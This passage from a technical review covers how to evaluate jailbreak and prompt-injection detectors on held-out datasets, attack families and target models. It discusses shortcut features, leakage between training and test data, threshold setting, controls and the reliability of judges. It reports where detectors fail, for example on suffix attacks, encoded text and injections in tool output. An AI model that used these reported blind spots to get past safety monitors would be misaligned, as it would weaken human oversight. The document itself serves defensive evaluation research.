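| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The largest gap is on a dataset that is half attacks, so sources with a single label are not the only problem. Across five mixed datasets, the gap averaged 12.5 points. The attacks in a dataset may share a style that its harmless prompts lack, and that difference may not hold in other datasets. The overall gap is smaller partly because it includes easy harmless datasets such as Dolly, where the probe was 99.6% correct without training on it.

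It is also hard to predict which datasets a probe will do poorly on. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet the Llama probe caught 90.8% of one and 42.8% of the other when each was left out of training. The same probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of them.

### Weights that depend on one dataset

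Fomin next checked whether a prompt's dataset could be identified from the activations. A classifier trained to do this was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Its accuracy was 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, which turns activations into a much longer list of features, each ideally standing for one concept. The probes could therefore have used this shortcut, but these results don't show whether they did.

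The weights give a more direct indication. Let *w<sub>j</sub>* be the weight of feature *j* in a classifier trained on every dataset, and let *w<sub>j</sub>*<sup>(−*i*)</sup> be its weight when dataset *D<sub>i</sub>* is left out. Fomin defines the feature's retention as

$$r_j=\min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A retention near 1 means the weight doesn't depend much on any single dataset. A retention near zero means the weight nearly disappears when one dataset is left out, and a negative retention means it changes sign. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 on Gemma-3-27B. These counts depend a good deal on the cut-off. The Llama share is 28% at 0.5, but would be 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

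Eight of the 14 Llama shortcuts were about as common in harmless prompts as in attacks. The other six were clearly more common in attacks, so comparing counts alone would not have exposed them as shortcuts. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin left out the Jayavibhav dataset.

The same calculation works for the weight of a phrase, but here it leaves out one attack method at a time instead of one dataset. The table extends the invented role-play example from the previous section to two more attack methods, with 100 successful and 100 failed answers for each. It shows how many successes and failures contain each phrase, and uses the log-odds score as the weight.

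| Phrase | Role-play | Appeal to authority | Multi-turn | Weight, all methods | Weight without role-play | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "step 1" | 60 / 2 | 50 / 3 | 55 / 2 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 0.95 |
| "as the character" | 40 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 3.4 | 0 | 0 |
| "of course" | 70 / 10 | 30 / 35 | 20 / 25 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

When all three methods are pooled, "as the character" looks almost as good as "step 1", but its retention of zero shows that it does not transfer. "Of course" is harder to spot by eye because it occurs under every method. It indicates success only under role-play, and without role-play it is weak evidence of failure.

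A useful phrase can have low retention. Like the two-benchmark ranking in the previous section, retention gives low scores to genuine refusal phrases that models use under only one attack method. In a regression, overlapping phrases such as "cannot" and "I cannot" can also score low because their weights are unstable. Retention is therefore best used to choose which phrases to inspect.

### Seven remedies that did not close the gap

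Fomin tried seven standard ways of making a classifier depend less on the dataset, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B.

| Remedy | Change in overall held-out score, in points |
|---|---|
| Train the classifier to hide the dataset's identity from a second classifier | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from large datasets less weight, in proportion to size | −1.0 |
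| Do the same in proportion to the square root of size | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and harmless prompts | 0.0 or −0.1, depending on the method |
| Delete the 22 shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

The loss in the second row came from the particular directions removed, since removing 16 random ones made almost no difference. The effect varied widely between datasets. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of email attacks, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Some of the information that identifies a dataset evidently also helps to recognise attacks. A lexicon would probably have the same problem, because deleting every word typical of emails could also delete the words that reveal an email attack.

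Deleting the 14 shortcut features on Llama changed the average AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap, though the gap itself is well supported.

Fomin also notes that the result depends on the choice of datasets. Leaving out one dataset is an easy test if a similar one stays in training. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench one at a time, the probe caught 71.1% of their prompts overall, but only 44.6% when both were missing from training. Datasets that look nothing like real traffic could make transfer look better or worse than it is. The test also uses fixed collections of prompts, so it doesn't measure how a detector handles attackers who study it and adapt, and a small gap doesn't guarantee safety in use.

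### Holding out attack families in agent security

A similar gap appears in a field where detectors use quite different evidence. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,047 sessions, some of them under attack, in which an AI agent used software tools. Four of their ten detectors read counts from the session, such as the number of tool calls or files opened. The other six are language models that read a text version of the same evidence, so none of the ten is a keyword list.

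The researchers tested every detector with two kinds of split. The first used five stratified folds, which kept each kind of attack in the same proportion in training and test data. The second used seven folds, each of which held out a whole attack family, along with harmless sessions that used the same tools. The table gives the AUROC for evidence from the agent's prompts, tools and messages, both alone and combined with a log of the operating system's activity.

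| Detector | Agent evidence, stratified | Agent evidence, family held out | Combined, stratified | Combined, family held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.922 | 0.703 | 0.988 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN (neural model for tables) | 0.933 | 0.633 | 0.986 | 0.874 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.925 | 0.688 | 0.984 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3-235B, not fine-tuned | 0.713 | 0.705 | 0.847 | 0.829 |

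Qwen3-235B was given only 14 labelled examples, in its prompt, and its score fell very little in the held-out tests. This suggests that those tests were not simply harder, and that the other detectors lost points because the random split had let them learn from the family that was later held out. A random split can also favour the wrong detector. On agent evidence alone, Qwen3-235B came last by a wide margin in the stratified test and narrowly first in the held-out test. Its lead is well within the margin of error, but the trained detectors' 0.2 advantage disappeared.

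King and colleagues also tested their detectors on sessions from a different agent program, and TabPFN's AUROC on the combined evidence fell to 0.662. They traced the drop mainly to a shortcut based on the number of files in the computer's temporary folder. The original agent program always wrote some files there, so the count was never zero in training, but it was zero in 57% of the new program's sessions.

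### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Holding out one dataset from a large collection still leaves many others to learn from. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) ran a harsher test by training on one dataset and testing on another. Their four datasets give 12 such pairings. Their baseline classifier uses embeddings, a neural network's numerical summaries of a text's meaning, rather than keywords. The table shows its accuracy, with results for training and testing on the same dataset in bold.

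| Trained on | WildGuardMix | WildJailbreak | BeaverTails | TomGibbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | **94.4%** | 92.5% | 68.3% | 77.6% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.6% | **95.5%** | 58.3% | 72.9% |
| BeaverTails | 74.3% | 68.4% | **82.2%** | 66.6% |
| TomGibbs | 57.3% | 59.7% | 57.8% | **95.3%** |
| No training, flag everything | 53.1% | 51.8% | 55.4% | 63.4% |

The average is 92% on familiar data and 70% across the 12 transfers. The only two transfers above 80% are between WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, which share some prompt texts, according to Qiu and Li. Without those two, the average is 66%, compared with 57% for flagging everything. Part of the drop comes from a change of task, because BeaverTails labels a question together with its answer, while the other datasets label only what the user wrote.

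Their own method, which compares a text with typical harmful and harmless examples, averaged 72% across the transfers. The choice of method therefore mattered far less than the change of dataset. Thresholds transferred badly too. The baseline classifier trained on TomGibbs wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless prompts in the TomGibbs test set, but 82% of those in WildGuardMix.

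## How should the held-out slices be designed?

Researchers often hold out a whole dataset, or whatever other unit their data came in. Someone who collects answers to train a lexicon can also hold out particular requests, attack methods or target models, because they know which ones produced each answer. Holding out a model tests whether the lexicon carries over to new models, while holding out an attack method tests whether it carries over to new attacks. In either case, a slice that looks new can still overlap with the training data.

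### The data as a table

Suppose a researcher rewrites each of 100 requests with 5 attack methods, sends every rewrite to 4 target models and saves one answer each time, which gives 100 × 5 × 4 = 2,000 answers. Each answer has a row in a table with its request, attack method, model, text and label. The 100 answers from one attack method on one model form a cell, so there are 20 cells. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses the same unit and calls it an attack source.

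Model outputs are partly random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Luo and Gowda collected up to five answers per prompt and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful. The success rate rose with the number of answers, mostly over the first three. Extra answers help with models that rarely produce harmful ones, since a cell with no successes has no examples from which to learn the words that signal success. But three answers per prompt make 6,000 rows from the same 100 requests, and all three answers to a prompt must stay on the same side of every split.

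The number of prompts can also vary by attack method and model. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 12 published sets of attack prompts. Most sets have 500 prompts, but one has 19, and another has 500 for three of the models and 42 for Llama 2. An average over all the prompts would mostly reflect the large sets, so each attack method should have its own result.

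The table is smaller for a prompt-side lexicon because many attack methods produce the same prompt whichever model receives it. If all five methods do, there are only 500 distinct prompts, and holding out one model would still leave every test prompt in the training data. Splits by model therefore make sense mainly for response-side lexicons.

### What each split tests

The sizes in this table are for the 2,000 answers. For the two family rows, we assume that two of the attack methods are kinds of role-play and two of the models come from the same developer. For the last row, we assume that one attack method and one model are newer than the cut-off date.

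| Split | Kept out of training | What the score estimates | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A random fifth of the answers | Performance on more of the same | 1,600 | 400 |
| Held-out requests | 20 requests, in every cell | Performance on new subjects | 1,600 | 400 |
| Leave-one-attack-out | One attack method | Performance on a new method, possibly similar to a known one | 1,600 | 400 |
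| Leave-one-family-out | Both role-play methods | Performance on a new kind of attack | 1,200 | 800 |
| Leave-one-model-out | One model | Performance on a new model, possibly related to a known one | 1,500 | 500 |
| Leave-one-model-family-out | Both models from one developer | Performance on an unrelated model | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attack and model both held out | Everything from one method or one model | Performance when both are new | 1,200 | 100 |
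| The same, with new requests | As above, plus 20 requests | Performance when all three are new | 960 | 20 |
| Later in time | Everything that involves a newer method or model | Performance after the list goes into use | 1,200 | 800 |

Holding out requests matters because a lexicon can learn topics instead of behaviour. If chatbots usually give away the endings of detective novels but protect those of thrillers, "detective" becomes a sign of success. Luo and Gowda broke down their word-based detector's results by request category and concluded that it had learned a mix of behaviour and topic words. A leave-one-attack-out split doesn't prevent this by itself, because all 100 requests also appear in the training data under the other four attacks.

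Attack methods in published data are easy to mistake for separate families. Three of the 12 sets that Tehabsim and colleagues used apply the same persuasion technique, with wording written by different language models. In two others, an attacking model keeps revising the prompt, and two more add a suffix to the request. Grouping these leaves eight families. If a test withheld one of the persuasion sets, the detector would still train on two very similar ones.

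Researchers should settle the attack families before seeing any scores, so that the results can't influence the grouping. King and colleagues grouped 12 kinds of attack into their seven families using threat lists from OWASP, an organisation that catalogues software security risks. Some prompts may still fit more than one family. *PIDS-Bench* sorts attacks by applying rules in a fixed order, and it checks for direct commands to ignore instructions before it checks for role-play. A prompt that contains both therefore goes in the direct-command group. Holding out the role-play group would leave some role-play in the training data unless the researcher also removed these mixed prompts.

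Model families need similar care because a model's name is a poor guide to its family. Vicuna 1.5, for example, is a further-trained version of Llama 2, so testing a lexicon on Vicuna 1.5 after training it on Llama 2 doesn't show whether it carries over to an unrelated model.

The time split is closest to how people use a lexicon, since they train it on existing attacks and models and then apply it to whatever appears next. Its score is harder to interpret because it combines three kinds of answers. Of the 800 test answers in the table, 300 come from the new method on older models, 400 from older methods on the new model, and 100 from the new method on the new model. The time split also requires dates. For datasets without dated snapshots, *Evaluation of knowledge graph embedding approaches for drug-drug interaction prediction*, which deals with the same problem for pairs of drugs, recommends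 splits with no shared members.

### Changing one thing at a time

When the researcher withholds both an attack method and a model, 1,200 answers remain for training and 100 for testing. The other 700 involve either the withheld method or the withheld model, so they can't go into the training set, but they make useful extra test slices.

Biologists use this design to predict which proteins interact. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* describes a scheme by Park and Marcotte with three kinds of test pair: both proteins occur in the training data, only one does, or neither does. An attack method and a target model also form a pair, but the two members are of different kinds, so there are four slices instead of three. If the researcher withholds 20 requests as well, the lexicon trains on 960 answers and the slices have these sizes:

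| | Familiar models | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar attack methods | 240 | 80 |
| New attack method | 60 | 20 |

All four slices use the same 20 new requests and the same lexicon, so differences in training data can't explain differences between the scores. The 240 answers in the top left are the baseline. The drop in score from the baseline to the 60 answers below it shows the effect of a new method, and the drop to the 80 answers on its right shows the effect of a new model. The 20 answers that combine the new method and the new model show whether the combined drop equals the sum of the two separate drops or exceeds it.

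Held-out slices that change only the model can make a detector look better than it is. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) gives an example, although its detector looks for made-up answers and doesn't use a word list. When only the model changed, the detector beat a simple baseline, the new model's own confidence, in 17 of 18 tests. When the dataset changed too, it did not reliably beat that baseline.

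Twenty answers are too few for a useful score, because at an attack success rate of 25%, only five would be successes. The researcher can repeat the procedure for all 20 cells and all five groups of 20 requests, which takes 100 lexicons. Each of the 2,000 answers is then classified by a lexicon built without data from its request, attack method or model.

### The procedure

In leave-one-attack-out with new requests, choosing phrases and setting the threshold both happen inside the loop, so each held-out attack gets its own phrase list and threshold.

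```
Before looking at any scores:
    Group near-identical requests; divide the groups into five parts
    Assign each attack and each model to a family
    Write down the settings to try and the rule for the threshold
    Save the splits with checksums

For each attack A:
    For each part Q of the requests:
        test  = answers obtained with A on requests in Q
        train = answers obtained with other attacks on requests not in Q
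        Remove from train anything that shares a template with test

        Set aside a quarter of the requests in train
        For each setting (phrase length, minimum count, list size, penalty):
            For each attack B in train:
                Choose phrases and fit weights without B
                    and without the requests set aside
                Score the answers obtained with B on those requests
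        Keep the setting with the best average score over all B
        Set the threshold from the scores it gave in those trials

        Choose phrases and fit weights again on all of train
        Score test once, with the list, weights and threshold fixed
        Save every score and verdict

Report the result for each attack, then the average
Run the controls on the same splits
```

For the other splits, the researcher replaces "attack" with "attack family", "model" or "model family". To hold out both an attack and a model, the researcher tests on one cell and trains only on answers that share neither its attack nor its model.

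With the 2,000 answers, each of the 25 passes trains on 1,280 and tests on 80. If the researcher tries 12 settings, each pass fits 49 lexicons, for a total of 1,225. Fitting that many is practical for word lists, which take very little computing, but large neural detectors would require a lot of it.

The inner loop leaves out a second attack, B, because the threshold has to work on unfamiliar attacks. Many researchers use a simpler arrangement. For example, *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) excluded one attack family from training and validation, then put 80% of the remaining attacks in training and 20% in validation. This keeps the test family unseen, but the validation attacks come from the same families as the training attacks, so a threshold that suits them may be too strict or too lenient for a new family. The arrangement did no visible harm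 in that study, where the detector, which reads graphs instead of words, caught 99.98% of the held-out attacks with no false alarms. However, all four families had the same goal, getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions, which may have made the held-out one easier to recognise.

The inner loop also has a drawback. With five attack methods, the lexicons used to set the threshold are learned from only three, so they may be worse than the final lexicon and their scores may be on a slightly different scale. Using more attack methods reduces both problems.

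Qian and colleagues show how to choose the threshold rule in advance. Their monitor reads a model's internal activations and raises an alarm when a run of attack prompts matches no known attack source. They set separate limits on false alarms for runs from a single known source and for runs that switch between known sources. Before testing any unseen source, they chose the lowest threshold that met both limits on known sources. When they repeated the experiment on a second data split, they recalculated the threshold using the same rule.

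A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. *PIDS-Bench* publishes one for each of its splits, so readers can tell whether someone adjusted a split after seeing the results.

Repeating the experiment with different divisions of the data shows how much a lexicon's result depends on any one division. Changing only the random seed is not enough, because some methods give the same answer whenever the data are the same. In *PIDS-Bench*, a neural detector trained with five seeds had thresholds from 0.01 to 0.904, while logistic regression on TF-IDF values had a threshold of 0.518 every time. Akinrele and Gowda divided their own prompts in two further ways and left the outside test sets unchanged.

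### Leaks between training and test

Most leaks come from treating two related examples as independent.

| Leak | Guard |
|---|---|
| The same request occurs on both sides under different attack methods | Hold out requests as well as attacks |
| Two requests are worded almost identically | Group similar requests before splitting |
| One template occurs on both sides with different content | Record each prompt's template and keep it on one side |
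| Paraphrases, encoded versions or repeated answers are on both sides | Split the originals first and keep all copies with them |
| A sibling of the held-out attack stays in training | Hold out the whole family |
| Harmless prompts are on both sides | Split them too, and remove duplicates |
| The researcher adjusts the threshold on the test slice | Set it from the training data alone |

#### Repeated requests

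A published attack set can contain far less variety than its size suggests. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the released prompts for one suffix attack all used the same request and differed mainly in the suffix. A lexicon learned from those prompts would contain the words of that request, and testing a detector on them would amount to testing it on one request hundreds of times.

They built a replacement from the same release by combining 850 distinct requests, 520 from AdvBench and 330 from HEx-PHI, with the attack's template and the released suffixes. They also tested these requests with the suffix removed, to separate the effect of the suffix from that of the request.

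The table shows the results for MTK, a detector that reads the target model's activations while the model processes the prompt. The detector's threshold was set for a target false positive rate of 5% on real users' prompts.

| Model | Caught, one request | Caught, 850 requests | Caught, 850 without suffix | AUROC, one request | AUROC, 850 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 11.4% | 11.2% | 93.5% | 0.942 | 0.940 |
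| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 96.9% | 0.918 | 0.851 |
| Mistral | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 0.981 | 0.978 |
| Vicuna | 2.6% | 1.8% | 6.7% | 0.850 | 0.745 |

The share of attacks caught barely changed, so the detector's failures on three of the models were not specific to one request. However, using a single request inflated the AUROC on Llama 3 and Vicuna. The column without the suffix shows that the suffix hid requests from the detector on both Llama models. On Vicuna, the detector missed most requests with or without the suffix.

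The researchers reused the suffixes without optimising them for the new requests, so the prompts test whether a detector recognises the attack's format, and some might not work as attacks. A response-side lexicon would need the models' answers to the 850 prompts, with new labels.

#### Near-copies and templates

Using many requests doesn't guarantee variety either. *Intent Laundering* (2026) compared every pair of requests in AdvBench and found that over 45% of requests had a near-duplicate at a similarity of 0.95. Splitting AdvBench randomly by request would put many of these near-duplicates on opposite sides. Grouping them before splitting solves this, provided that A, B and C all go in the same group whenever A resembles B and B resembles C.

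For larger collections, *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL* describes a free program that clusters similar items and assigns the clusters to training or test. The program was designed for biological data. The paper proves that finding the best split is NP-hard, so the program searches for a good one. With 100 requests, a person can check the groups by hand.

Text similarity is a poor way to find shared templates, because the template may be a small part of a long prompt. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) checked for overlap by comparing four-word sequences. About 80% of the sequences in the test attacks never occurred in training, and the check found no near-duplicates, even though both sets used the same attack templates by design. The surrounding documents differed and made up enough of the text to hide the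 repetition. A column in the table that names each prompt's template shows directly which prompts share one.

Shared templates don't always explain a good score. Akhi's detector improved sharply after training on 24 examples of the withheld attacks. To test whether it had just memorised their templates, Akhi chose 24 examples that used only some of the opening phrases, encodings and other template parts, then tested the detector on attacks that used none of those parts. Accuracy still rose from 80.6% to 97.6%, about the same as on attacks that reused the parts.

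#### Copies of the same example

When researchers enlarge a dataset by generating variations, versions of the same prompt can end up on both sides of the split. All the ordinary harmless prompts in *PIDS-Bench* are paraphrases that GPT-4o-mini wrote over one to three rounds of rewriting, so the benchmark keeps each original and its variations on the same side. In a table of model answers, all the answers to one prompt also need to stay on the same side.

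#### Sibling attacks

A few training prompts in the same format as the test attack can decide the result. MTK compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmful. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the harmful ones with prompts in the format of the suffix attack, and kept these separate from the test prompts. On Llama 3, the share of suffix attacks caught rose from 0.2% to 100%. Replacing the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts left the share at 0.2%. The suffix-format prompts had a similar effect on Vicuna and a smaller one on Llama 2, but on Mistral they lowered the share from 44% to 32%.

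Fomin saw a large loss when AdvBench and HarmBench were both missing from training, but removing the whole jailbreak category lowered performance by only one point. It is worth running one test that holds out a single attack and another that holds out its whole family, because the difference between the results shows how much the lexicon relied on other attacks in that family.

#### Harmless prompts and refusals

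Harmless prompts get less attention than attacks, but they often recur across datasets, and the false positive rate looks too low if the same ones are in both training and test. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts in the 18 datasets had an exact duplicate in another dataset. All of these were harmless, and they included common instructions and email headers.

A response-side lexicon has a similar problem with stock refusals, because a model may give the same refusal to every attack. When the attack is new but the model is familiar, this isn't really a leak, since the model would repeat itself in real use too. But one sentence repeated 60 times can dominate a slice. The researcher can report one score that counts every answer and another that counts identical answers once.

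A held-out slice also needs examples of both labels in the same format. Akhi tested the detector on text in encodings it had never seen. After training on the 24 extra attacks, it caught 96.0% of the harmful prompts, up from 23.3%, but passed only 9.3% of the harmless ones, down from 92.0%. The detector had learned to flag encoded text, which would have looked like a success on a slice made up only of attacks. For response-side lexicons, the equivalent is a slice with both successful and failed attempts from every cell, as far as the data allow.

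#### Thresholds

Small changes in a threshold can have large effects on the detection rate. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of the suffix attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at a false positive rate of 7.6%. A researcher who chose the threshold after seeing the attack's scores could report that the detector caught every attack instead of missing most of them, and the false positive rate would still look reasonable.

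Tehabsim and colleagues calculate the threshold from harmless prompts only. If *C* is a set of harmless prompts kept apart from the test, *s*(*x*) is the detector's score for prompt *x*, and α is the false positive rate they are willing to accept, the threshold is

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\left(\{s(x): x\in C\}\right)$$

Here *Q*<sub>1−α</sub> is the 1−α quantile of the harmless prompts' scores, so a share α of those prompts score above it. With 200 harmless prompts and α = 5%, the threshold lies just below the ten highest scores. A response-side lexicon can use the same rule, replacing the harmless prompts with failed attacks from the attack methods that remain in the training data.

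### Controls

A low score on a held-out attack might mean that the lexicon doesn't transfer, that the attack is hard for any lexicon, or that there was too little training data. A high score might come from a leak. Controls help distinguish these explanations.

**Shuffled labels.** Several times, the researcher shuffles the labels of all 2,000 answers and reruns the whole procedure. The average AUROC should be close to 0.5. If it is clearly higher, information about the test labels is probably getting into the choice of phrases or settings. This control won't reveal near-copies, because shuffling gives a copy and its original unrelated labels.

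A second version shuffles labels only within each cell, which preserves the cell's success rate. A held-out attack has answers from four models, and it may succeed much more often on one than on the others. A lexicon that only picks up that model's style can then score above 0.5 even after the shuffle. Comparing the shuffled score with the real one shows how much of the result could come from detecting the model.

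**A ceiling, with training sets of equal size.** To find out how well a lexicon could do on an attack, the researcher trains one on that attack's own answers. Training and test requests must still be different. With 20 requests held out, three lexicons can take the same test of 80 answers:

| Lexicon | Training answers from the tested attack | Training answers from the other four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
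| Transferred | 0 | 1,280 | 1,280 |
| Mixed | 256 | 1,024 | 1,280 |
| Ceiling | 320 | 0 | 320 |

If all three lexicons do badly, the attack's answers may not contain words that separate success from failure, in which case better transfer wouldn't help. If only the transferred lexicon does badly, such words exist but differ from those for the other attacks. The ceiling lexicon is learned from a quarter as much data as either of the others, so it can score below them. The mixed lexicon is the fairer comparison because it uses as much data as the transferred one.

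*The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It tests classifiers that tell machine-written text from human writing by its predictability and variety, not by particular words. Classifiers trained separately for each model and setting had an average AUROC of 0.974, while classifiers tested on a model left out of training averaged 0.929. This 4.5-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of leaving the model out, because the second group also trained on text from many settings mixed together, which is a harder task. Classifiers trained on the same mixture and the same amount of text, but with the tested model included, did slightly worse than those trained without it, by 0.4 points.

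Equal training set sizes also matter when comparing different splits. In the worked example, the training sets range from 960 to 1,600 answers, and the simplest solution is to cut them all to 960. Size may not affect the score, since Akhi's neural detector scored 76.2% with a quarter of the training prompts and 75.5% with all of them. But a lexicon could be more sensitive to size, because with fewer answers, more useful phrases fall below the minimum count.

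An untrained detector, such as a hand-written refusal list, can serve as a baseline for the held-out slices. It learns nothing from the training answers, so withholding an attack can't affect it. If its score also drops on the held-out attack, the answers to that attack are probably harder to judge by keywords. *PIDS-Bench* uses hand-written rules, fixed before testing, as a reference for its trained detectors.

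The researcher trains a classifier on the same phrases to predict which attack method or model an answer came from. Blind guessing would be right 20% of the time for the method and 25% for the model. A much higher accuracy means that the phrases contain information about the source, as the activations did in Fomin's experiments, but it doesn't prove that the lexicon uses that information. If the classifier can identify the model from refusals alone, the part of the lexicon that recognises refusals may not carry over to a new model.

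The next step is to calculate the AUROC a detector could get from knowing only the source of each answer. Suppose role-play succeeds 80% of the time and the other four methods each succeed 20% of the time. A program that identified the method perfectly, and scored each answer by that method's success rate, would have an AUROC of 0.72 on a random split. Within a single held-out attack, every answer comes from the same method, so the program would give them all the same score and its AUROC would be 0.5, the same as chance.

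Akhi ran a check of this kind on the position of instructions in a prompt. A rule that used only position was right 54.4% of the time on prompts where guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so position alone predicted little better than chance.

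## What should be measured on each slice, and against which labels?

A lexicon's score on a held-out slice measures its agreement with the labels, which usually come from another judge that also makes mistakes. If that judge is less accurate on the new attack than on the old ones, the lexicon can seem to fail on cases it classified correctly. The scores therefore mean little until the labels have been checked.

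### How well judges agree with people

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six judges with human verdicts on 300 answers, 200 to jailbreak prompts and 100 to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The label for each answer was the majority verdict of three experts, who agreed with each other about 95% of the time.

| Judge | Agreement with people | False positive rate | False negative rate |
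|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written refusal list | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |
| Calling every answer a failure | 63.3% | 0% | 100% |

The last row is not in the paper but follows from the error rates, which imply that 110 of the 300 answers were successes. The refusal list agreed with people less often than a judge that labelled every answer a failure would have.

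The harmless prompts explain part of this. A normal answer to a harmless question contains no refusal, so the list counts it as a successful attack. If it miscounted all 100 harmless prompts this way, it wrongly flagged 22 of the 90 failed attacks, or 24%. The 56% figure is a good reason to be cautious about the list, but it probably overstates the list's errors on attacks alone.

Newer judges do better on similar material. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six of them on two sets of answers with human labels. The most accurate was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer covers each one. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of 400 answers from four models, with a false positive rate of 5.8%. StrongREJECT, which first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, reached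 89.5%, and the HarmBench classifier reached 88.3%.

Mu's second set, JailMeter-Eva, has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, of which only 73 were successes. Accuracy is a poor measure on a set this unbalanced. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the set and, in *JailMeter*, tested a judge that filters refusals by keyword and passes the rest to Llama Guard. The judge was 77.9% accurate although it caught none of the 73 successes.

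Both papers tested StrongREJECT on those 330 answers. Its F1 was 37.5% with GPT-4o mini and 85.0% with the Qwen model in Mu's test. Mu's test used a Qwen model without safety training so that the judge would not refuse to read harmful text. A paper therefore needs to name both the judging method and the model behind it.

The definition of success also has to stay the same across slices. Mu counts partly successful answers as successes in the first set, while Huang and colleagues require a complete answer. A lexicon trained under one definition and tested under the other would show a gap unrelated to attacks or models.

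Errors can be much larger on a wider range of attacks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that their judge, a group of language models, missed 16.4% of the harmful answers and flagged 37.9% of the acceptable ones. They had tuned it to miss few harmful answers, which raises the number of false alarms. They also note that encoded and fictional answers are hard for both people and models to judge.

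Their human labels also have limits. Nine people labelled the first 40 answers, with a reliability of 0.88 for the final verdict, but only one person labelled each of the other 819. The labelled set contains no answers to two attacks that the group added later, so the judge's error rates on those two are unknown.

### Labels that came from keywords

A lexicon trained on labels from a refusal list mostly reproduces that list, and a test that uses the same labels gives it a higher score for doing so.

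Suppose a researcher labels the 300 JailbreakBench answers with the refusal list and then tests two detectors against those labels. The first is a copy of the list, so it scores 100%, although it agrees with people on only 56% of the answers. The second is better and agrees with people on 90%, but it scores at most 66%. It can match the list only where both agree with people, which is at most 56% of the answers, or where both disagree with people, which is at most 10%.

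Holding out an attack doesn't expose the problem, because the same keyword list labels the held-out answers too. A lexicon that has relearned "I cannot" from the list will transfer almost perfectly to every slice labelled this way, but the small transfer gap shows only that the list labels answers consistently.

Using keywords to select the answers in a test can also distort it. Huang and colleagues removed answers with phrases such as "I'm sorry" from JailMeter-Eva because those are easy for most judges. A list of refusal phrases would match few of the remaining 330 answers, so it would label nearly all of them successes and be right about 22% of the time. The set can reasonably test phrases that signal success, but it can't show how well such a list recognises refusals.

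Labels generated by a rule do less harm in training than in testing. If people label the test slices, a lexicon that has merely copied a bad rule will score low.

### Judges whose errors vary by attack

Suppose a lexicon classifies every answer correctly under every attack, but the judge that supplies the labels mislabels 5% of the answers to role-play attacks and 20% of the answers to a new attack. The lexicon then scores 95% on role-play and 80% on the new attack, and the judge's errors account for the whole 15-point gap.

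*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested language-model judges on human-labelled answers, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for every pair of attack and target model. The judges' accuracy depended heavily on the pair, so checking a judge on one attack or model is weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives a formula for the resulting distortion. Let *p<sub>j</sub>* be the true success rate under condition *j*, which here would be an attack method. Let *α<sub>j</sub>* be the judge's false positive rate under that condition and *β<sub>j</sub>* its false negative rate. The judge's figure for the success rate is then off by

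$$b_j=\alpha_j(1-p_j)-\beta_j p_j$$

and the measured difference between conditions *a* and *c* is off by *b<sub>a</sub>* − *b<sub>c</sub>*. Equal error rates don't guarantee a fair comparison. If the judge gets 10% of successes and 10% of failures wrong under both attacks, true success rates of 60% and 20% become 58% and 26%, so a difference of 40 points shrinks to 32.

Crayton's own experiment was about invented facts, not jailbreaks. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, and follow-up prompts then pressured them in different ways. The automatic scorer did well overall (F1 of 0.916), but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. Those rates come from 1 error in 38 and 7 in 21, and a statistical test could not rule out equal rates.

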